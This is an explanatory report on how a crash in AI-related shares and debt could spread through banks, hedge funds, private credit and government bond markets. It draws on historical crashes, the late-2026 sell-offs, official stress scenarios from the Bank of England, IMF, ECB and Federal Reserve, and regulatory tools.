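A fall in growth and tax revenue hurts a government's finances right away, but lower interest rates help only as old bonds mature and the government replaces them with cheaper ones. The Bank of England noted that governments have been selling shorter-term bonds, so a rise or fall in interest rates would affect their budgets sooner than before.

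The evidence that AI has already raised government borrowing costs is weak. Long-term government bond yields in the euro area and elsewhere reached their highest levels in two decades in 2026, but Vamvakidis and Wu attributed the rise to energy prices, worries about public finances and, in some cases, strong growth. In July the Bank of England found little sign that AI borrowing was crowding out governments or other businesses. The Bank expected hyperscalers to issue $305 billion of bonds in 2026, much less than the roughly $1.8 trillion that the US government borrowed to cover its deficit in the 2025 fiscal year.

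How dangerous a crash would be depends mainly on whether investors still treat government bonds as a safe place for their money. The IMF found that in both March 2020 and April 2025, yields on US government bonds fell as markets panicked, then rose once the panic passed a certain point. Price-sensitive investors, such as investment funds and foreigners, now own at least half of the government debt of the United States, Japan, the euro area and the UK, according to IMF estimates cited by the Bank of England. The ECB warned about the growing role of investors who borrow to buy government bonds and react quickly to news.

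A rise or fall in yields would affect banks quickly, because they own many government bonds and similar securities. US banks had $325.1 billion of unrealized losses on their securities at the end of March 2026, according to the FDIC's *First Quarter 2026 Quarterly Banking Profile* (2026). Banks would take these losses only if they sold the securities before they matured. If a crash lowered yields, the losses would shrink, which would help banks absorb bad loans. If it raised yields, the losses would grow just as borrowers were drawing on their credit lines, and a bank that had to sell bonds to fund those loans would have to take the losses.

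## What did earlier crashes and the 2026 sell-offs show?

Share prices have often crashed without causing a financial crisis. On October 19, 1987, the S&P 500 fell by 20%, partly because many funds followed rules that made them sell as prices dropped, yet the US economy kept growing until 1990. The 1929 crash came before a wave of bank failures and the Great Depression, although economists disagree about how much of the Depression it caused. Loans to stockbrokers had by then reached about $8.5 billion, nearly a tenth of the value of all shares on the New York Stock Exchange. US margin debt in 2025 was nearer 2% of the value of listed shares.

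### The dot-com crash and the crisis of 2008

| | 2000–2002 | 2007–2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the S&P 500 | 49% | 57% |
| Fall in the Nasdaq Composite | 78% | 56% |
| Length of the US recession | 8 months | 18 months |
| Fall in US output | about 0.3% | about 4% |
| Peak US unemployment | 6.3% | 10% |
| US bank failures | 17 (2000–2002) | 322 (2008–2010) |

The dot-com crash caused larger initial losses than the 2008 mortgage crisis. Nasdaq-listed companies lost about $5 trillion in market value, or half of a year's US output. In April 2008, the IMF estimated that losses on US mortgages and related debt would be about $945 billion, or 6% of output.

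Most people who lost money on internet shares had bought them with savings, so they owed nothing afterward. Lenders lost money too. The phone company WorldCom went bankrupt in July 2002 with about $41 billion of debt, and roughly one in ten companies with speculative-grade ratings defaulted in the worst 12 months. But insurers, pension funds and bond funds held much of this debt and could absorb the losses slowly. WorldCom's bondholders could sell their bonds but couldn't demand early repayment.

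In 2008, the losses fell on firms that had borrowed heavily and had to keep renewing their loans. At the end of 2007, the investment bank Bear Stearns had $11.8 billion of its own capital and $383.6 billion of liabilities, so a 3% fall in the value of its assets would have wiped out its capital. It borrowed as much as $70 billion in overnight loans. In March 2008 its lenders and clients pulled out, and its cash reserves shrank from about $18 billion to $2 billion in three days. Other firms owned similar mortgage securities, so each forced sale lowered the value of their assets as well.

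### A study of 140 years of bubbles

Two crashes are too few to show that borrowing caused the difference between them. In *Leveraged bubbles*, Jordà, Schularick and Taylor (2015) tested the idea with yearly data on share prices, house prices and bank lending in 17 advanced economies from 1870 to 2013.

They counted a rise in prices as a bubble if inflation-adjusted prices went more than one standard deviation above the country's long-run trend and then fell by more than 15% within three years. Requiring a fall excludes booms that later profits justified, but it also means that nobody can apply the definition to a boom that hasn't ended. The results changed little when the economists dropped this requirement.

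They then sorted recessions into those that came within two years of a financial crisis and all others. These are the counts after the Second World War:

| Bubble before the recession | Recessions | With a financial crisis | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 2 | 8% |
| Shares only | 37 | 7 | 19% |
| Housing only | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| Shares and housing | 18 | 11 | 61% |

Share bubbles were common, and most passed without a crisis. They look more dangerous before the war, when 6 of the 10 recessions that followed a bubble in shares alone involved a crisis.

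Jordà and colleagues then estimated how the growth of bank lending during the preceding boom affected the chance of a crisis. In the postwar data, faster lending growth raised that chance sharply if shares and housing had both been in a bubble, but had no detectable effect after a bubble in shares alone. Given one crisis recession and one normal recession, the full model assigned the higher crisis probability to the crisis recession 82% of the time, compared with 69% for a model that used only the country.

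They also measured how much bubbles reduce output after a recession. After an ordinary postwar recession, output per person was about 8% above its starting level five years later. After a housing bubble with above-average credit growth, it was about 7.5 percentage points lower than that, so there was almost no growth. After a share bubble with above-average credit growth, it was 1.5 points lower, which is within the margin of error. In the full sample since 1870, the effect of this kind of share bubble was larger, at about 3.7 points, and statistically significant. Part of the damage comes from the financial crises that often accompany bubbles, but the effects remained, though smaller, when the economists allowed for this.

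*Bubbles, Credit, and Their Consequences* (2016), a short article that draws on the same data, pointed out that few savers borrow to buy shares, while most home buyers need a mortgage. US mortgage debt was about 15% of the value of the housing stock before the First World War, and that ratio has since more than tripled.

The study is the best long-run evidence available, but it fits the AI boom imperfectly. It counts lending by banks and similar institutions but not by nonbanks, such as the bond buyers and private credit funds that supply much of the money for AI. Its method might therefore classify a bubble in AI shares as one with little credit behind it, even if AI companies had borrowed heavily. A few dozen companies also owe most of the debt for AI, whereas in 2008 millions of households owed mortgages and cut their spending to keep paying them.

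### The falls of October to December 2026

The Nasdaq Composite, an index of the companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange, reached a record high on October 6, 2026, and then fell in several steps.

| Close | Nasdaq Composite | Change on the day | Below the October record |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 5 | 24,315 | −5.5% | about 12% |
| November 20 | 22,618 | −5.3% | about 18% |
| December 4 | 24,187 | −2.4% | about 12% |

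Chip makers' shares fell further. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). It dropped about 17% in the week to November 20 alone, according to *AI stocks suffer their worst beating in years*, a market blog post by Mark (2026).

The first big fall came two days after Democrats won the US midterm elections. The S&P 500 had its worst day since April 2025 as investors worried about bans on new data centers, according to KIRO 7's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026). UBS analysts estimated that pauses in construction could put around 30% of the US capacity expected in 2028 at risk, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Goldman Sachs economists thought federal law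 was unlikely to change and saw state and local bans as the main near-term risk, Wallstreetcn reported.

CoreWeave's shares fell 12%, and the cost of insuring its debt against default rose to a record. A limit on construction should help companies that already own working data centers, because computing power would stay scarce, but investors seem to have worried more about whether such companies could keep raising money. That had become harder since interest rates rose in late summer.

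The November 20 sell-off was triggered by a report that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was examining Nvidia's accounting. Nvidia fell 14%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026). The December 4 sell-off was triggered by news that OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearly 20% below its internal target for the quarter, along with a report that Nvidia would miss a deadline for filing its accounts (Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026)).

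The three triggers had little in common, but each hit much the same group of shares. On November 20, the memory makers Micron and Sandisk, the chip designers AMD and Broadcom, and CoreWeave all lost between 12% and 16%, according to *뉴욕증시, 나스닥 5.3% 폭락...기술주 매도세 극심* (이, 2026). Owning all five gave an investor very little diversification that day. Shares outside technology gave some protection, as shares of household staples makers rose 0.7% and Walmart rose 1.5%.

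### How far the losses spread

Bond investors reacted much less than shareholders. Investment-grade credit spreads widened by only 11 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) while the S&P 500 fell by almost 10%, according to EconoTimes' *CCC Bond Spreads Top 1,200 Basis Points as Credit Stress Splits* (2026). That widening would have cut the value of a typical bond by about 0.8%, assuming the bond loses 7% when its yield rises by one percentage point. Wallstreetcn reported that the spread on US investment-grade bonds was 87 basis points in late October, below its ten-year average of about 109. In December 2008 it was above 600.

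The weakest borrowers fared much worse. Companies rated CCC, near the bottom of the scale, were paying over 12 percentage points more to borrow than the US government by late November.

Bond buyers had begun to treat AI companies differently before shares fell. In September, they were cautious about AI companies' bonds but bid eagerly for those of banks and industrial firms, according to Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026). In early November, AI companies had to offer about 18 basis points more than their existing bonds paid in order to sell new ones, compared with under 7 for other companies. On a $25 billion sale, the 11-basis-point difference costs about $28 million a year, a small sum for a hyperscaler. The difference suggests that buyers were nearing the amount of AI debt they wanted to hold, but it is only weak evidence that they feared default.

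Hyperscalers sold $67 billion of bonds in about a week just before the November 5 fall, which took their total for the year to $296 billion. The sell-off hasn't yet tested whether they can borrow on this scale in a falling market. Microsoft's sale was its first in dollars since 2017. Goldman's analysts thought some companies were borrowing early because they knew buyers might not always be so willing.

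Forced selling played a part in the falls. On November 26, the Bank of England judged that existing weaknesses had amplified some market moves but that spillovers across markets had been limited. According to Morningstar, hedge funds reducing their borrowing had added to the swings in share prices. Market participants also told the Bank that hedge funds' sales had helped push up French government bond yields during political uncertainty in France. UK government bonds traded normally, and the UK financial system was resilient.

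The Bank published this judgment before the December 4 fall, and banks and private credit funds are slow to report. US banks don't report fourth-quarter results until January. Private credit funds value their own loans, usually once a quarter, so losses from November might not appear until early 2027. Rising yields on traded software loans were an earlier warning sign.

### What an 18% fall can show about a 45% one

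Some of the links described in earlier sections appeared in the autumn. Shares of AI companies in different businesses fell together, and hedge funds sold as prices dropped. Investors still treated US government bonds as safe. The yield on the ten-year bond dropped by as much as 0.14 percentage points on November 20 and fell again on December 4, so banks and pension funds that owned such bonds gained on the worst days for shares.

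Nvidia's shares fell by about as much as official stress scenarios assume for much wider groups of shares. By November 20, Nvidia was about 48% below its October record and had lost around $2.6 trillion of market value, more than half of what all Nasdaq companies lost in the dot-com crash. Its shareholders bore the loss, and no crisis followed. The shares rose 31% on the next trading day, according to Mark (2026) in *Nvidia got its bounce. Credit markets aren't buying the whole story*.

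A 45% fall across the market would do more than two and a half times the damage of an 18% fall, because many contracts have no effect until prices cross a threshold. With a 70% limit on margin loans, for example, an 18% fall triggers margin calls only for investors who borrowed more than 57% of the value of their shares, while a 45% fall triggers them for everyone who borrowed more than 39%. A large group of investors who borrowed half the value of their shares would therefore get margin calls only in the 45% fall.

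A bigger fall can also pass losses to the lenders. A hedge fund with the IMF's average leverage has $2.60 of assets for each dollar of capital. If it owned only AI shares and didn't sell, an 18% fall would cost it 47 cents of that dollar, and its banks would lose nothing. After a 45% fall, its assets would be worth $1.43 and it would owe $1.60, so its capital would be gone and its banks would lose 11 cents of every dollar they lent. Real funds hedge some of their bets and sell before this point. This protects their banks, but the selling pushes prices down for everyone else. The Bank of England warned that in a more severe shock, investors who lost money on shares might also sell government bonds.

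Government bonds might not provide the same relief in a larger crash, because November's fall may have ended before the point at which yields started rising in March 2020 and April 2025.

Two months is also too short a time to judge. In 2007 the S&P 500 peaked in October and was 10% lower by late November, much as in 2026, and Lehman Brothers didn't fail until the following September. The Nasdaq fell 34% in the five weeks after its peak in March 2000, regained much of the loss by September, and then fell for two years. WorldCom went bankrupt 28 months after the peak. The calm of late 2026 is good evidence that the financial system can handle a sudden fall of this size, but little evidence about the defaults and job losses that might follow a long one. US payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November, though consumer sentiment improved.

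### Which crash is closer?

Today's finance resembles 2000 more than 2008, mainly because investors can't quickly withdraw most of the money at risk. Shareholders would take the first and largest losses, and much of the debt for data centers is long-term debt that buyers can't redeem early. Meta's special purpose vehicles look like the off-balance-sheet vehicles that banks ran before 2008, which also relied on a sponsor's guarantee. But the bonds for Meta's El Paso data center mature in 2048, whereas the banks' vehicles and similar programs had issued about $1.2 trillion of short-term debt, much of which came due within weeks. When buyers stopped renewing that debt in August 2007, the banks had to step in.

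The largest companies also earn far more than the internet and phone companies of 2000 did, which makes them less likely to default. But high earnings did not protect their share prices. Nvidia's shares fell in the week it reported that its revenue had more than doubled. According to Goldman, the five hyperscalers' combined capital expenditure exceeded their cash from operations in the third quarter of 2026, so their earnings no longer fully pay for the boom. If lenders pulled back, the hyperscalers could survive by building less, while CoreWeave and other smaller operators would be in much the same position as the new phone companies in 2001.

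The comparison with 2000 becomes less comforting each year as AI debt grows. AI-related companies had issued $705 billion of debt in 2026 by late November, EconoTimes reported, a little over 2% of US output. Goldman expected hyperscalers' bonds and project loans to total almost $740 billion in 2027, excluding borrowing by smaller operators, chip makers and electricity companies. These sums are still small compared with the housing boom, when US mortgage debt grew by about $5 trillion between 2001 and 2007, more than a third of a year's output. Defaults on AI debt could therefore match or exceed those of the telecom bust and still cause far smaller losses than those of 2008.

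Hedge funds are the main exception. Their lenders can raise margin requirements or refuse to renew loans within days, as Bear Stearns' lenders did. The funds have also borrowed far more than AI companies. Most of that money isn't invested in AI, but losses on AI shares could force the funds to sell other assets.

Central banks may also be less able to help than they were after the dot-com crash. The Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001, which made it cheaper for companies and households to refinance their debts. On December 4, 2026, with AI shares falling, traders still saw a 95% chance that the Fed would raise rates the following week. Weak employment figures that day led them to expect two further increases in 2027 instead of three.

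## How much damage do official stress scenarios find?

The sell-offs of late 2026 ended well short of a crash, so central banks have to use models to estimate the damage from a larger fall. A scenario is a set of assumed shocks, such as a fall in share prices, which a model converts into estimates of lost output or bank losses. A stress test applies a scenario to banks' accounts to see whether they would still have enough capital. Neither shows how likely the shocks are.

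### The Bank of England's AI correction

In July 2026 Bank of England staff modeled an AI correction that starts in the United States, when investors lower their expectations of AI's productivity and profits. They assumed that US shares fall by 45% over six quarters, that corporate credit spreads rise by 3.5 percentage points, and that the dollar stays weaker. In the model, UK output falls by 2.2 percentage points. The UK produces roughly £3 trillion a year, so the loss would be about £65 billion, or more than £900 per person.

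| Cause | Share of the effect | Fall in UK output |
|---|---|---|
| Higher credit spreads | about 50% | 1.1 points |
| Lower share prices | about 36% | 0.8 points |
| Everything else, presumably including the weaker dollar | about 14% | 0.3 points |

Higher borrowing costs do more damage than falling share prices, partly because UK indices contain few AI companies, while UK companies borrow in markets that move with global investor sentiment. A British manufacturer that has nothing to do with AI would pay more for its next loan and might cancel a new factory.

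The assumed 45% fall in shares is severe, close to the 49% that the S&P 500 lost after 2000 but smaller than the 57% it lost after 2007. AI companies make up about half of the index, so they would have to lose 90% of their value to cause that fall on their own, or 70% if the other half fell by 20%. The scenario therefore makes most sense as a general crash that begins with AI.

The rise in credit spreads is harder to judge because its severity depends on the borrower. Spreads on US investment-grade bonds were about 0.9 percentage points in late October 2026. Adding 3.5 points would take them to about 4.4, compared with more than 6 in December 2008. A bond that loses 7% when its yield rises by one point would lose more than a fifth of its price if its yield rose by 3.5 points. A rise of that size is less extreme for the riskiest borrowers. Yields on software loans had already risen by about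 four points during 2026, although part of that came from a general rise in interest rates. Even so, a 3.5-point rise would push the interest bill of the software company in the earlier example above its profit.

The speed of the fall matters too. If shares fell 45% evenly over six quarters, they would lose about 9.5% each quarter, slow enough for hedge funds to reduce their borrowing gradually. The Nasdaq fell by 18% in just over six weeks in the autumn of 2026, and a 45% fall at that speed would produce many more margin calls.

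The Bank's scenario also ties lower AI profits to lower productivity, but profits could fall without productivity falling. The ECB warned in November that competition from cheaper AI models could undermine share prices, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026). Cheap models would hurt the companies that built expensive data centers but help businesses that use AI. The loss of output might then be smaller than the Bank estimated, even if AI shares fell as far.

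### Could UK banks bear it?

Bank of England staff compared the AI scenario with earlier stress tests, rather than running it through each bank's accounts, and concluded that its economic effects were milder than those the banks had already withstood. In the 2025 test, UK output fell by 5%, unemployment rose to 8.5%, house prices fell by 28% and the Bank's interest rate reached 8%. The big UK banks' combined capital ratio dropped from 14.5% to 11%, and none of them had to raise more capital. The 2024 test covered two recessions, one with high interest rates and one with low rates, and an AI correction could come with either.

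This comparison is reasonable for ordinary loans, because households and small businesses default mainly when people lose their jobs and customers. It is weaker for loans to hedge funds and private credit funds, which could lose a lot of money on AI while output is still growing. A test with a larger fall in output therefore doesn't necessarily include larger losses at these funds.

The conclusion may also soon be out of date. In July the Bank of England said the risks had been contained so far because the amount of outstanding AI debt was modest, but that this was "changing at pace". It cited a Barclays projection that hyperscalers would raise $240 billion from investment-grade debt in 2026, compared with the $150 billion to $170 billion of senior debt that the six biggest US banks typically issue in a year. By November the Bank itself expected hyperscalers to issue $305 billion of AI-related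 bonds.

The Bank's most important assumption was that the markets for US and UK government bonds would keep working normally even as government debt rose relative to output. The Bank acknowledged that the consequences could have been more serious if these markets had come under pressure.

The evidence on that assumption is mixed. In April 2026 the IMF noted that shares and long-term government bonds had fallen together in the United States, the euro area, Japan and the UK after the war in the Middle East began. It took this as a sign that government bonds were losing their role as a safe haven, because shocks that raise inflation hurt both. The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned in an annex that hedge funds might unwind their basis trades in government bonds. This unwinding and stress in the repo market, where the funds borrow against the bonds, could make each other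 worse.

Evidence from autumn 2026 was more encouraging. US government bonds rose on the worst days for AI shares, and in November the Bank of England found that the gap between buying and selling prices for UK government bonds had stayed within its historical range. Hedge funds' net borrowing in the repo market had also fallen somewhat since July. But the Bank's assumption is much safer if an AI correction comes from falling profits, which would probably lower inflation, than if it comes from rising interest rates, which would hit shares and bonds together.

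### The IMF's growing concern

The IMF stress-tests banks worldwide. In its adverse scenario of October 2026, banks as a whole remained resilient, but banks holding 22% of global bank assets ended up with less capital than regulators require, according to Vamvakidis and Wu. A year earlier, the figure was 18%.

The 22% figure is the share of the world's bank assets held by banks that miss their limits, not the share of assets that banks would lose. A bank that narrowly misses its limit counts as much as an insolvent bank of the same size. If one bank with 4% of the world's bank assets had slipped from just above its limit to just below it, the share would have risen from 18% to 22%. The increase could also reflect weaker banks, a harsher scenario or both.

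These figures also don't measure the effect of an AI correction. According to the IMF's *Online Annex* (2025), the 2025 test was based on stagflation, a slump with high inflation. The annex charts the scenario's path for growth, unemployment, interest rates and corporate bond spreads, but not for share prices. Vamvakidis and Wu described how disappointing AI investment and profits could trigger a fall in AI-related assets, but did not say how large it would be. The 22% is therefore best read as a measure of how many banks are fragile before AI is considered.

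In January 2026, IMF economists estimated that a moderate fall in AI share prices, together with tighter credit, would cut world growth by about 0.4 percentage points. World growth was then a little above 3% a year, so this would be a slowdown rather than a global recession.

The IMF's warnings grew stronger over the following months. It had already said in its *Global Financial Stability Report* (2025) that an abrupt fall in prices could force investors to cut borrowing, and that unusual correlations between assets could make this worse. In April 2026 it described the effect of circular financing on financial stability as modest. In October it listed an AI correction as one of three main risks, alongside a sharper rise in government bond yields and cyberattacks.

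The change is smaller than it looks, because in April the IMF was assessing one type of deal, while in October it was ranking the risk of a fall in all AI-related assets. It did find new reasons for concern between April and October, including more borrowing by hyperscalers and by investors in AI shares. According to Vamvakidis and Wu, governments also had much less room to support the economy after a shock than in the past. This evidence doesn't show how large the losses would be.

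### The ECB and the Federal Reserve

The ECB and the Federal Reserve published reviews in November 2026. Their estimates focus more on how much money is exposed to AI than on how much a correction would reduce output.

Euro area banks have little direct exposure to AI-related assets, and the ECB's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, attributed their strength to ample cash, capital well above the minimum and healthy profits. The ECB was more concerned about the wider economy, where optimism about AI was partly offsetting the damage from higher energy prices. Losing that optimism would hurt the economy when it was already under strain. Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026) reports that the ECB also compared the boom to the dot-com bubble and was concerned that debt-funded investment could spread losses beyond the stock market.

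The Federal Reserve put the largest US banks' AI exposure at close to $1 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). The figure covers large technology companies, data-center developers, special purpose vehicles, private credit funds and the electricity companies involved in financing advanced computing.

Very profitable companies probably owe much of the $1 trillion. If a fifth of the exposure defaulted and the banks recovered half of that amount, they would lose about $100 billion. In its 2025 stress test, the Federal Reserve assumed that US share prices fell by 50% and unemployment rose to 10%. The 22 banks in the test would have lost more than $550 billion, and their combined capital ratio would have fallen from 13.4% to 11.6%, still well above the minimum. Losses on AI of $100 billion would add less than a fifth to that total.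 They would matter more to a bank that had lent heavily to a few data-center developers, a risk that averages across banks don't show.

The Federal Reserve also studied how much companies have borrowed and promised. 龙 reported that debt issued for advanced computing reached more than $680 billion by October 2026, about five times the total for all of 2023. This borrowing accounted for about 31% of the investment-grade bonds issued by nonfinancial companies, up from less than 6% in 2023. Outstanding public debt was more than $1.1 trillion, not counting private loans, which the Federal Reserve could not measure precisely.

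A Federal Reserve report found that seven companies had more than $3 trillion of commitments, which had grown faster than their debt (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*). The companies also had more than $800 billion of debt on their balance sheets in mid-2026. If the $3 trillion excludes this debt, the two figures add up to about $3.8 trillion, close to the Bank of England's estimate of just over $4 trillion for six companies. However, another account of the report, by 龙, includes infrastructure debt in the $3 trillion. In that case, the Fed's total is at least a fifth smaller than the Bank of England's.

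The Federal Reserve saw both a benefit and a risk in circular financing. A large company that has guaranteed a small operator's debt could absorb the losses in a downturn and spare the rest of the financial system. But the same guarantees could leave large companies with far more at risk than their recorded debts suggest. Which effect is larger depends on the size of the downturn. A company like Nvidia could easily cover the failure of one customer, but in a severe downturn it would have to cover many failures at once while its own sales were falling.

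The Federal Reserve's report also includes a survey in which New York Fed staff ask outside experts what risks worry them. In autumn 2026, 87% of respondents named AI as a risk, up from 50% in the spring. The next most cited risks were a broad fall in risky assets (52%) and higher long-term interest rates (48%).

These percentages show the share of respondents who mentioned each risk, not how likely or harmful they thought it was. Respondents considered cyberattacks and unsustainable government debt the risks with the most severe consequences. The broad AI category included AI-driven cyberattacks and complex financing as well as a fall in share prices. The survey took place in September and October, before November's sell-offs.

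### Where the institutions agree and differ

| Institution and date | What it estimated | Result | Judgment on banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England, July 2026 | effect of a 45% fall in US shares on UK output | 2.2 points lower | UK banks could bear it |
| Vamvakidis and Wu (IMF), October 2026 | bank capital in a general adverse scenario | banks with 22% of assets miss their limits | resilient overall, with many weak banks |
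| ECB, November 2026 | euro area banks' exposure to an AI correction | not material | strong, but linked to nonbanks |
| Federal Reserve, November 2026 | large US banks' exposure to AI-related borrowers | close to $1 trillion | sound and resilient |

All four institutions consider AI valuations high, expect banks as a group to survive, and say they know least about nonbanks. The IMF includes weaker banks in countries that the other three don't supervise, so its 22% doesn't necessarily contradict their confidence.

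They differ more on how the AI boom compares with earlier ones, largely because their assessments date from different times. In January 2026 BIS economists judged the risks moderate, partly because the AI boom was still smaller than the dot-com boom. By November the Federal Reserve thought the pace of investment could soon exceed that of the 1990s telecom boom, though it noted that hyperscalers' strong cash flows had limited their need to borrow until 2026. A ten-month-old judgment about AI debt therefore deserves much less weight than a recent one.

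The OECD estimates that private credit's role in AI investment almost quadrupled between 2024 and 2025. This suggests that official scenarios should emphasize private lenders, about which regulators have the least data.

### The Bank of England's private markets exercise

The Bank of England is trying to fill this gap with an exercise on private equity and private credit, its second "system-wide exploratory scenario", which began in December 2025. Banks and investment firms all receive the same scenario and report what they would do, and the Bank then checks whether their plans are compatible. In an ordinary stress test, a regulator calculates each bank's losses separately.

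Suppose ten software companies each have a $50 million loan that falls due during a recession. Each company's private equity owner plans to find a new lender, so together they need $500 million. The private credit funds expect withdrawals and plan to make only $200 million of new loans, so six of the ten companies can't refinance. The funds also plan to draw on their credit lines, which their banks plan to cut. A regulator who tested one firm at a time would miss these conflicts because each plan looks sensible on its own.

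In the Bank's first exercise of this kind, which ended in 2024, about 50 firms described how they would respond to a sudden rise in government bond yields and a fall in the prices of risky assets. Some nonbanks expected to borrow more in the repo market than banks were willing to lend. Several types of investor planned to sell sterling corporate bonds at the same time, in amounts the market could not easily absorb. The gilt market held up, partly because pension funds had kept more cash since the 2022 crisis.

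In July 2026 the Bank of England was still examining how stress could spread through private markets, and it planned to publish its final report in early 2027. The exercise is a better test of software loans than the AI scenario because it includes the firms that make the loans. But participants only describe what they would do in a crisis, and they may behave differently in a real one. A fund manager may also be reluctant to tell a regulator that it would stop investors from withdrawing.

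### Unknown holders and missing feedback

Official scenarios are least reliable where regulators don't know who holds the debt. Suppose $100 of data-center bonds lose 30% of their value. If ten insurers own $10 each and have $8 of capital each, every insurer loses $3 and survives. If a single hedge fund owns all the bonds and borrowed $75 from banks to buy them, the same $30 loss wipes out its own $25 and costs the banks $5. The ECB called AI financing opaque because companies own stakes in one another and promise to buy one another's products, which makes it hard to tell who would bear such losses.

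A scenario can also leave out second-round effects, the further losses that occur when firms react to the original shock. For example, hedge funds might sell government bonds to cover losses on AI shares. The omission matters less for share prices, because the total fall of 45% that the Bank of England assumed may already include the effects of forced selling.

The IMF's bank test has a similar gap if it stops after calculating each bank's capital. Suppose a bank ends the test with $80 of capital and $1,000 of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 8%, when its limit is 9%. If it can't raise capital, it has to cut those assets by 11%, to $889. If all the banks in the IMF's 22% were this short and responded in the same way, global bank lending would shrink by about 2.4%. Companies that lost credit would invest less or default, causing more losses at banks that had passed the test.

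Some omissions make the results too pessimistic. Banks can raise money from shareholders, companies can postpone investment, and investors with spare cash can buy assets that others have to sell, as Citadel did in July 2026. Central banks have also bought government bonds in past crises to keep the market working. A model that ignored these responses would overstate the damage from a brief panic.

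### Several shocks at once

The way institutions test for risks doesn't match their warnings. In November the Bank of England said AI-related links made it more likely that several risks would occur together. But its July report assessed an energy shock and an AI correction separately. It used past tests to show that UK banks could withstand the energy shock, and a different scenario to examine the AI correction.

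A bank can pass a separate test for each of two shocks and still fail if both occur. Suppose it starts with a capital ratio of 13% and has a minimum of 10%. An AI correction alone would lower the ratio by 2 points to 11%, and an energy shock alone would lower it by 2.5 points to 10.5%. Both shocks together would lower it to 8.5%, even if neither made the other worse.

The two shocks may well make each other worse. Higher energy prices raise inflation, and central banks respond by raising interest rates. The Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System*, published in May, described how higher rates could reduce the value of banks' fixed-rate assets, make it harder for heavily indebted companies to refinance, and lead banks to lend less. An AI correction during such a period would hit borrowers who were already paying higher interest. By November, according to Xinhua, the ECB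 expected long-term government bond yields to rise further from their highest levels in two decades.

The 2025 test of UK banks partly covers this combination, because it paired a deep recession with an interest rate of 8%. This gives some support to the Bank's conclusion about banks, but it doesn't apply to hedge funds, private credit funds or data-center operators, which did not take part in the test.

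### Estimates from past crashes

Modelers must use history to estimate how much a fall in share prices reduces spending or how many companies default when spreads rise. These estimates work best if the next crash resembles previous ones.

Investment-grade companies have rarely defaulted, even in bad recessions, partly because they were spread across many industries. Advanced computing now accounts for almost a third of new investment-grade debt from nonfinancial companies, so past default rates come from a more varied mix of borrowers than the one now issuing bonds. Hyperscalers may prove safer than the average company in that history because they earn so much, but their bonds are far more likely to lose value together.

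The same problem is worse for loans secured on AI chips. Lenders know roughly what an empty office sells for in a recession, but hardly anyone has had to sell hundreds of thousands of used AI chips at once. If a test assumed that lenders would recover 60% of such a loan and they recovered only 30%, their losses would be 75% higher than the test predicted.

Models based on past crises may also overstate the risk. One based on 2008 would include the collapse of banks that had little capital and relied on overnight loans. Large banks have since had to hold much more capital and cash, so such a model would exaggerate the danger they face from AI. The largest gap in the evidence is on private credit, which has grown since then and has never been through a long recession at anything near its present size.

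## What can regulators do about it?

Regulators have much more power over banks than over the funds and companies that carry most of the exposure to AI. They can make a bank hold more capital against a loan to a data-center developer, but in most countries nobody can require this of a private credit fund that makes the same loan. A rule for banks may therefore protect depositors without reducing the total amount at risk.

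| Tool | What it reaches | Who holds it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasable capital buffers | banks' losses of any kind | Bank of England, Federal Reserve, euro area authorities | nonbanks |
| Charges and limits for one sector | bank loans to AI companies and private credit funds | bank regulators | debt that nonbanks buy |
| Margin rules | borrowing against shares and bonds | Federal Reserve, securities regulators | much hedge fund borrowing |
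| Fund rules | withdrawals from funds and borrowing by them | securities regulators | US funds for large investors |
| Disclosure rules | leases, guarantees and purchase contracts | securities regulators, accounting standard setters | unlisted companies |
| System-wide exercises | links between banks and nonbanks | Bank of England | firms take part voluntarily |

### Capital that banks can use in a downturn

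A capital buffer is capital that a bank must hold above its minimum requirement. If the regulator can lower the buffer in a downturn, banks have less reason to cut lending. Suppose a bank has $13 of capital and $100 of risk-weighted assets, and must keep a ratio of 13%, including a two-point releasable buffer. It then loses $1.50 on loans connected to AI. To get back to 13%, it would have to shrink its risk-weighted assets to about $88. If the regulator releases the buffer, the remaining $11.50 of capital can support almost $105 of risk-weighted assets.

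The UK's main buffer of this kind is 2% of risk-weighted assets. In November 2026 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, also proposed a power to cut the buffer for large domestic banks to zero in a shock. Banks would rebuild it over several years, with 12 months' notice of each stage, according to Financial News' *PRA proposes power to cut O-SII bank buffer rates to zero* (2026). Without that notice, banks might hold on to the released capital because they would soon need it again.

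These buffers are poorly aimed at AI. The rate depends on where the borrower is, so a UK bank that lends to a US data center normally applies the US rate. The Federal Reserve kept that rate at zero from 2016, when it gained the power to set it, through 2025.

### Charges and limits for one sector

In October 2026, Vamvakidis and Wu called for sector-specific capital and concentration requirements on banks' exposure to AI, private credit and other nonbanks. A capital requirement makes a bank set aside more money for each loan to a sector, and a concentration requirement limits its total lending to that sector.

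Under the international Basel standards, a bank can't lend more than 25% of its Tier 1 capital to one borrower or group of connected borrowers. Borrowers may count as connected if one gets at least half of its income from the other, so regulators could already treat some data centers and their tenant as one borrower. But a bank could lend 20% of its Tier 1 capital to each of a chip maker, a neocloud, an AI lab, a developer and a software fund without breaking the limit, and one shock could hurt all five.

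US regulators tried a softer version in 2006. They told banks to manage their risks more carefully if construction loans exceeded their capital or commercial property loans exceeded three times their capital, but they did not set a cap. Friend, Glenos and Nichols, who studied the policy for US bank regulators in 2013, found that the thresholds identified the riskier banks, but about 23% of the banks above both still failed between 2008 and 2011, compared with 0.5% of those below both.

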